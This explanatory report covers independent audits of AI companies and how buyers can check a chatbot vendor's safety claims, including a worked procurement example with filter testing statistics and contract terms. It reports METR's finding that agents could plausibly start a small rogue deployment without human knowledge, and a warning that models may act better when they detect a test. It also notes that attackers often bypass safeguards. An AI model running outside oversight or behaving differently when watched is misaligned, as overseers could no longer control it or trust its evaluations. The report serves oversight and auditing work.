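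METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It considered what harmful actions the agents were capable of, whether they might attempt them and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust against security measures. It expected the risk to grow within months.

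The publication rules were better than in earlier assessments, when companies had to approve some of METR's reports. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish. No company could block the final public report, though they all got a draft a week before publication and METR made minor changes in response.

METR was frank about the weaknesses of this arrangement. Any company could have quit without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. To keep good relations with the companies, it avoided obvious comparisons between them and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and these compromises may not have affected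 them much, but the compromises matter more to a customer who wants to know which of the four companies monitors its agents best.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next assessment examined one company in more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team was at Anthropic from mid-August to late October and put in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. During the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

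METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The assessment also shows what an outsider can learn from a company's private documents. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

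The public statement matched the central estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close to two that estimate was or how unsure Anthropic was about it. Both affect how to read Anthropic's safety claims, because the company has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed that threshold.

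The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers now have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR doesn't sell Claude.

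Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of the METR team in its offices. Older agreements restricted reviewers more. Days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their METR review, which they based on a single internal report. Anthropic let them publish it without redactions. But if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only those the company finds acceptable.

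The eleven-week assessment looks close to level 2 in length and access. But its subject was narrow, and it provides almost no evidence about whether Anthropic's classifiers cover every way of accessing Claude.

### Who pays the auditor

METR accepts free access and computing credits but not payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But Accenture will be paid by the company it evaluates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a wider interest in AI models appearing safe.

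Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Other team members could own shares if they disclosed them, because so many AI experts have worked for these companies. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, a strict separation of auditing from consulting, and fees that don't depend on the audit's result.

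They would also limit the share of revenue an audit firm gets from one client. Auditors in other fields often use a limit of 10% or 15%, which would be hard to meet here. A firm with eight equally large clients gets 12.5% of its revenue from each, and there may not be eight frontier developers willing to hire it. At level 3, the money would have to come from a source other than the audited company, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. There is little evidence about which of these works best. The authors called for progress by the end of 2026, but in September, Anthropic wrote that there was still no settled system.

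An auditor who takes no fee can still depend on the company being audited. METR needs developers to give it access next year, just as some SOC 2 auditors need a software provider to keep sending them clients. Illinois will reduce this problem slightly by requiring annual audits from 2028, because a large developer won't be able to refuse every auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body, modeled on the PCAOB, that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their credentials.

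The people promoting these audits have interests of their own. The Decoder reports that AVERI's funders include AIUC, which sells AI certificates, and employees of leading AI companies. Staff from AIUC and METR also contributed to the proposal. These ties don't make the proposal wrong, but the disclosure rules it recommends for auditors would also be useful for the people promoting it.

### Proving that a filter ran

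An ordinary log is only as reliable as the company that keeps it. At the highest levels, auditors would want records that the company couldn't fake, and one way to get them is to use secure hardware:

1. The auditor tests one version of the classifier and computes its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The company loads the classifier into a protected area of a chip, which is designed to keep even the company's own administrators out.
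3. The chip computes the fingerprint of the program it is running, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

If they match, the chip was running the version the auditor tested. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) found that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips reduced their throughput by only 4–8%. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have used the same kind of chip to test a model without revealing the weights to the evaluator or the questions to the company. As of January 2026, they had tried this only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

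A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics, so the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip's manufacturer, as they would with secure hardware. The company first publishes a code that commits it to one classifier without revealing how the classifier works. For each request, the company can then compute a proof that this classifier produced the result, and anyone can verify the proof without seeing the classifier.

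These proofs have been far too slow to use on everything. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving 40 million checks a year would take 10 million hours, or about 1,140 machines running around the clock. A classifier can be much smaller than that model, and methods have improved, so the actual time could be a lot lower.

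An auditor could also ask for proofs of only a few requests. Suppose the company commits to a list of the day's requests before it knows which ones the auditor will choose. If the classifier skipped 2% of them, a random sample of 150 would include at least one skipped request about 95% of the time. Even at 15 minutes each, 150 proofs would take less than 38 hours on one machine.

The sample is useful only if the list is complete. Anthropic's contractor platforms would have produced no records at all, so a search for false records of the classifier running would have missed them. A company could solve part of this problem by building the model so that it can't release an answer without the classifier's approval, then having the chip sign for both programs together. The auditor would still have to account for every other chip that could be running a copy of the model.

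Neither method shows that the classifier prevents harm. The signed records would still be flawless if an engineer set its threshold so high that it never blocked anything. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts can still bypass safeguards about half the time. Perfect records showing that those safeguards were running wouldn't have changed that figure.

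Tests that measure the harm directly can also mislead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a model may behave better for the auditor than for customers. An auditor with logs of real conversations can check for this, which is another reason to want more than API access.

### Audits that become box-ticking

If regulators asked only for a signed record proving that a filter ran, companies would have a reason to perfect the record and much less reason to improve the filter. Regulators might still be tempted by this standard because such records are easy to check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests, instead of working through a list the company has approved, and to widen an audit when they find something worrying.

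That freedom makes audits harder to compare, since two good auditors might test different things and disagree. The authors suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, has said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

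Auditors also need a claim they can check. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' statements about how well their safeguards work are often too vague to verify, and full access to every log and chip wouldn't solve that problem.

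## A worked purchase: how a buyer can check a stated safeguard

Any buyer can ask a vendor to restate a vague claim in a form that somebody could check, even though few can send a team into a vendor's offices for eleven weeks, as METR did at Anthropic. The best time to ask is before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale.

Lakeside, an invented health insurer, wants a chatbot to answer its members' questions about bills and coverage. It expects 400,000 conversations a year, and the vendor charges $240,000 a year. On its website, the vendor promises "human oversight at every step", a self-harm filter, no training on customer data and a clean SOC 2 report.

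### Four claims, rewritten

| Claim | Version Lakeside can check | Document to request | Live test | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A trained employee approves every answer about coverage before the member sees it | Approval log with times and corrections | Plant wrong answers among the drafts | The chatbot can't send an unapproved coverage answer |
| Self-harm filter | The filter checks every message on Lakeside's website and app, in English and Spanish. It misses at most 2% of risky conversations. When it detects one, the chatbot shows a crisis line and alerts a nurse. | Settings of the live system; daily counts of messages and checks | Risky and harmless test conversations | Warranty that names the filter; retest after each change |
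| No training on customer data | Neither the vendor nor its suppliers train any model on Lakeside's conversations or on anything derived from them | List of suppliers and the vendor's data terms with each | Plant invented phrases and ask for them later | The ban binds suppliers; written proof of deletion at the end |
| Clean SOC 2 report | An independent accountant tested the security controls around this chatbot over a stated period | The full Type 2 report | Ask for one control's records from a date Lakeside picks | A new report every year |

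Lakeside first asks who the humans are and learns that they are its own employees, who will approve the chatbot's draft answers on a screen that the vendor supplies. This is a reasonable design, but Lakeside has to staff it. If the chatbot drafts 60,000 coverage answers a year, employees have to approve about 240 every working day. At three minutes each, that takes 12 hours. If Lakeside assigns one person to the job for four hours a day, that person has one minute for each answer.

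The approval log won't necessarily reveal the problem. Reviewers who approve 99.9% of drafts may have an excellent chatbot, or they may have stopped reading. Lakeside can find out by planting 40 drafts with serious errors, such as the wrong deductible, and counting how many the reviewers catch. (Somebody has to make sure that the planted drafts never reach a real member.)

The claim about training is the hardest to test. Lakeside could put invented phrases into its test conversations and later try to make the chatbot repeat them from an unconnected account. If the chatbot repeats them, the data has leaked, through training or some other route, but if it doesn't, Lakeside has learned very little, because models don't repeat most of the text they learn from. Lakeside therefore has to rely mainly on the documents and the contract. The rewritten version includes anything "derived from" the conversations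 because the vendor might otherwise strip out members' names, train on what is left, and believe that it has kept its promise.

### Two hundred conversations

To test the filter, Lakeside writes 200 conversations in which a member shows signs of suicidal intent. Some are direct, some use slang, and others begin with a question about a bill and reach the subject only after 20 messages. A clinician decides beforehand that each one should trigger the filter. Testers then type them into the chatbot the vendor has set up for Lakeside's members, since a sales demonstration may have different settings.

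If the filter catches all 200, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at 3/200, or 1.5%. Suppose one in 1,000 of Lakeside's conversations shows these signs, or 400 a year. At a miss rate of 1.5%, the filter would miss six of them.

The bound applies only to conversations like those Lakeside tested. If none of the test conversations were in Vietnamese, it provides no evidence about members who write in Vietnamese. Ten rewordings each of 20 basic conversations are also weaker evidence than 200 different conversations. If the filter treats all rewordings of the same conversation alike, Lakeside has effectively tested only 20 cases, and the bound is about 14%.

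Lakeside also needs to test the filter on harmless conversations, because a filter that flagged everything would catch all 200 risky ones. The filter might flag "This bill is killing me," which is usually a complaint about a bill. If it flagged 5% of harmless conversations, Lakeside's nurses would get about 55 false alerts a day.

The contract needs a pass mark, but requiring the filter to catch all 200 risky conversations would be unfair to the vendor. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% keeps the vendor's promise of at most 2%, yet it would pass that test only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If Lakeside tested 1,000 conversations and allowed up to 12 misses, the same filter would pass about 79% of the time, while a filter that misses 2% would pass only about 4% of the time. The bigger test costs more, but the vendor has a good reason to help pay for it.

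Lakeside also wants to know whether the filter stays switched on. The vendor already runs the chatbot for other customers and offers logs for 60 days of the past year. Lakeside picks the days at random and, for each one, compares the number of messages the filter checked with a separate count of all messages. If the counts match on all 60 days, the upper bound on the share of days with a gap is 3/60, or 5%, which is about 18 days a year.

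The sample would miss an outage lasting a full week about 28% of the time, so Lakeside would do better to ask for both totals for all 365 days. These totals fit in a small spreadsheet and contain nothing private about other customers' users. Sampling makes more sense when somebody has to read each record.

### A new model needs a new test

Three months after the purchase, the vendor replaces the model behind the chatbot. Both bounds assume that the future resembles the sample, and a new version breaks that assumption even if it is better on average. Even if the filter is a separate program that nobody has changed, the new model could put the crisis line after three paragraphs about deductibles, where users may miss it. The old logs also can't show that the filter still runs, because engineers may have connected the new model by a different route and forgotten to include it.

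Lakeside can repeat its test fairly easily if it has kept some unused conversations. It shouldn't rely on the first 200, because they are now in the vendor's logs, and the vendor may have adjusted the filter to catch them.

Suppose the chatbot now misses three of 200 fresh conversations, after missing none before. That could be bad luck, since if both versions were equally good, a total of three misses would all fall on the new version about one time in eight. But Lakeside doesn't have to prove that the chatbot got worse. A well-written contract requires the vendor to show that the chatbot still misses no more than 2%, and with three misses in 200, the upper bound on the miss rate is nearly 4%.

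### Reading the SOC 2 report

The vendor's report is a Type 2 with a favorable opinion for the period from October 2025 to March 2026. Lakeside reads the system description and finds that it covers the vendor's email product but not the chatbot. The report is still useful if the same staff and servers support both products, but it can't show that any safeguard in the chatbot was running.

By December the report is also eight months out of date. Vendors often fill this kind of gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has tested that statement.

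Lakeside then looks for exceptions. The auditor checked 25 software changes and found that two had gone live without approval. The vendor calls the report clean because the overall opinion was favorable. Two out of 25 is 8%, but with such a small sample the true share could be as high as 23%. An unapproved change could switch off Lakeside's filter, so Lakeside should ask what the two changes were and what the vendor did about them. It shouldn't reject the vendor just for having exceptions. The accounting firm Plante Moran advises readers that a "perfect" report doesn't really exist and is no better than a transparent one.

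The descriptions of the tests matter too. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns about audits that rely heavily on asking staff, and about the "test of one". An auditor who inspects a single security alert shows that the alert system works, but not that anyone dealt with the alerts for the rest of the period. KPMG sells these audits, so it benefits if buyers demand thorough ones, but its advice agrees with the PCAOB's rule that asking alone is never enough.

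Plante Moran suggests vetting the auditor by checking that the firm is licensed, looking up its latest peer review in the AICPA's database, and asking whether it has a business relationship with a compliance software provider. These checks take only a few minutes and are worth doing after the allegations against Delve.

The list of "complementary user-entity controls" is the easiest part to overlook. It sets out what the customer must do for the vendor's controls to work. Lakeside has to close the accounts of employees who leave, keep the filter switched on in its own settings, make sure a nurse answers the alerts and staff the approval screen. If a Lakeside manager turns off the approval step during a busy week, members will get unchecked answers about coverage, but the vendor's next SOC 2 report could still show no problems.

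### What to put in the contract

Lakeside's tests can only show how the chatbot behaved before the purchase. Lakeside needs contract terms to cover what happens afterwards, and it can borrow some from the US government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's purchasing, issued a contract clause on large language models that became mandatory on October 19, 2026. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power.

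A warranty should name the control. A warranty that the vendor "takes reasonable steps to protect members" would leave Lakeside arguing about what is reasonable. If the vendor instead warrants that the filter described in an attached schedule checks every message and meets the agreed pass mark, Lakeside only has to show a gap in the logs or a failed test. The contract should also override the vendor's online terms, which may let the vendor change the service whenever it likes. GSA's clause overrides such terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

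Lakeside needs notice before a planned change. GSA's clause requires vendors to report within seven days any material change that weakens guardrails or performance, but Zava points out that the seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so the warning may arrive after the harm. The clause is better on replacement models, because the vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 before a minor one. Lakeside could run its fresh test conversations during that time.

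The vendor may not control the timing, because it probably gets its model from another company. Anthropic, for example, gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026. Customers would have plenty of time for a 30-day test if their vendor passed on such a notice within a week, but only 19 days if it waited six weeks. GSA's clause gives the vendor five business days to pass on the news.

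Lakeside also needs written permission to test the live system, since a vendor's standard terms may forbid automated testing. And it should define which incidents the vendor must report. Under GSA's clause, a contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation. Lakeside could use the same deadline but replace "material violation" with something easier to judge, such as the filter being off for more than an hour.

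Finally, the contract has to state what happens when a safeguard fails. Lakeside might ask for the right to suspend the chatbot and its payments immediately, a deadline for repairs, and a refund if the vendor misses it. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government can suspend use of a model at any time. If the government ends a contract because of the vendor's failure, the vendor owes at most 25% of the order toward the cost of shutting down the system, which would be $60,000 on Lakeside's $240,000 order. For a self-harm filter, the right to suspend probably matters more than the refund, because a refund can't undo the harm if the filter misses a crisis.

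### What governments take on a vendor's word

GSA's clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It gives agencies some evidence that most private customers never see, but it still relies on vendors in several places:

| Subject | What the agency can get | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
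| The system's behavior | Its own automated tests of the system its staff use | Nothing, if it runs the tests and they fit the purpose |
| Weakened guardrails | Notice within seven days | That the vendor noticed the change and judged it material |
| Subcontractors | Signed statements, and records of how the vendor vetted them | That the statements are true |
| Deletion of data | Written documentation covering copies, backups and fine-tuned models | That no copy remains |
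| An agent's actions | A summary of recorded steps and data sources | Anything the system doesn't record |

The right to test is the strongest of these, but an agency has to decide what it is testing for. The clause lists bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". According to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the digital rights group EFF told FedScoop that she didn't know exactly what the last term meant. A vendor can't design for an undefined standard, so buyers have to make their demands as precise as the claims they expect from vendors.

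That wording comes from a broader federal policy. An executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the White House budget office (OMB) explained how to apply it in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The minimum evidence is an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, instructions for users and a way for users to report bad answers. The vendor writes all the documents. Hickok (2026) criticizes the policy in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

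The government is stricter about its own high-impact uses of AI, such as decisions about benefits. The policy summarized in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) requires agencies to manage the risks of these uses through steps such as testing the AI before deployment and monitoring it afterwards, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The agency is responsible for producing the evidence, much as Lakeside is responsible for staffing its own approval screen.

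The European Union offers public buyers voluntary model contract clauses for AI, updated in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version requires risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight, and gives the buyer a right to audit. But the parties themselves write the annexes that describe the oversight measures and the level of accuracy, so a city gains very little if the entry says only "appropriate human oversight".

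### How buyers check in practice

The best evidence on buyers' habits comes from hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used AI or other predictive models, and most of those hospitals got the models from their medical records software vendor. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had used their own data to check the models' accuracy, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have done these checks.

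These figures may overstate how much checking hospitals did, because hospitals reported on themselves and "checked" could mean anything from a careful study to a few hours' work. The survey was also mostly about predictions, such as which patients will deteriorate. A hospital can compare a prediction with what happened to the patient, but someone has to read a chatbot's answers to judge them.

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversaw AI purchases in seven US cities. They found that some AI tools never went through the usual purchasing process, for instance because they were free or cheap, or because a supplier had added AI to a product the city already used. A careful questionnaire for new vendors doesn't help in those cases. Lakeside would have the same problem if its email provider switched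 on an AI assistant.

### Buyers without bargaining power

A clinic with six employees can't rewrite a large vendor's contract and may not even get a reply to its questions, but it can test the product. Thirty risky conversations take about 90 minutes at three minutes each. If the filter catches them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%, which isn't very reassuring. A test this small is much more useful for exposing a bad filter. A filter that misses 10% of such conversations would miss at least one of the 30 about 96% of the time.

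The clinic can also check whether the vendor has a completed AI-CAIQ questionnaire in a public registry or an AIUC-1 certificate for the exact product. It should save a dated copy of the vendor's safety claims, which could help a regulator if the claims turn out to be false. A monthly subscription can partly replace audit rights, because a customer who can leave in 30 days has less need to prove a breach. Clinics could also share a set of test conversations and compare results, or buy through an association large enough to negotiate.

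Some protection doesn't depend on the vendor. The clinic can permanently display a crisis line number above the chat window, where the public will see it whether or not the filter is working.
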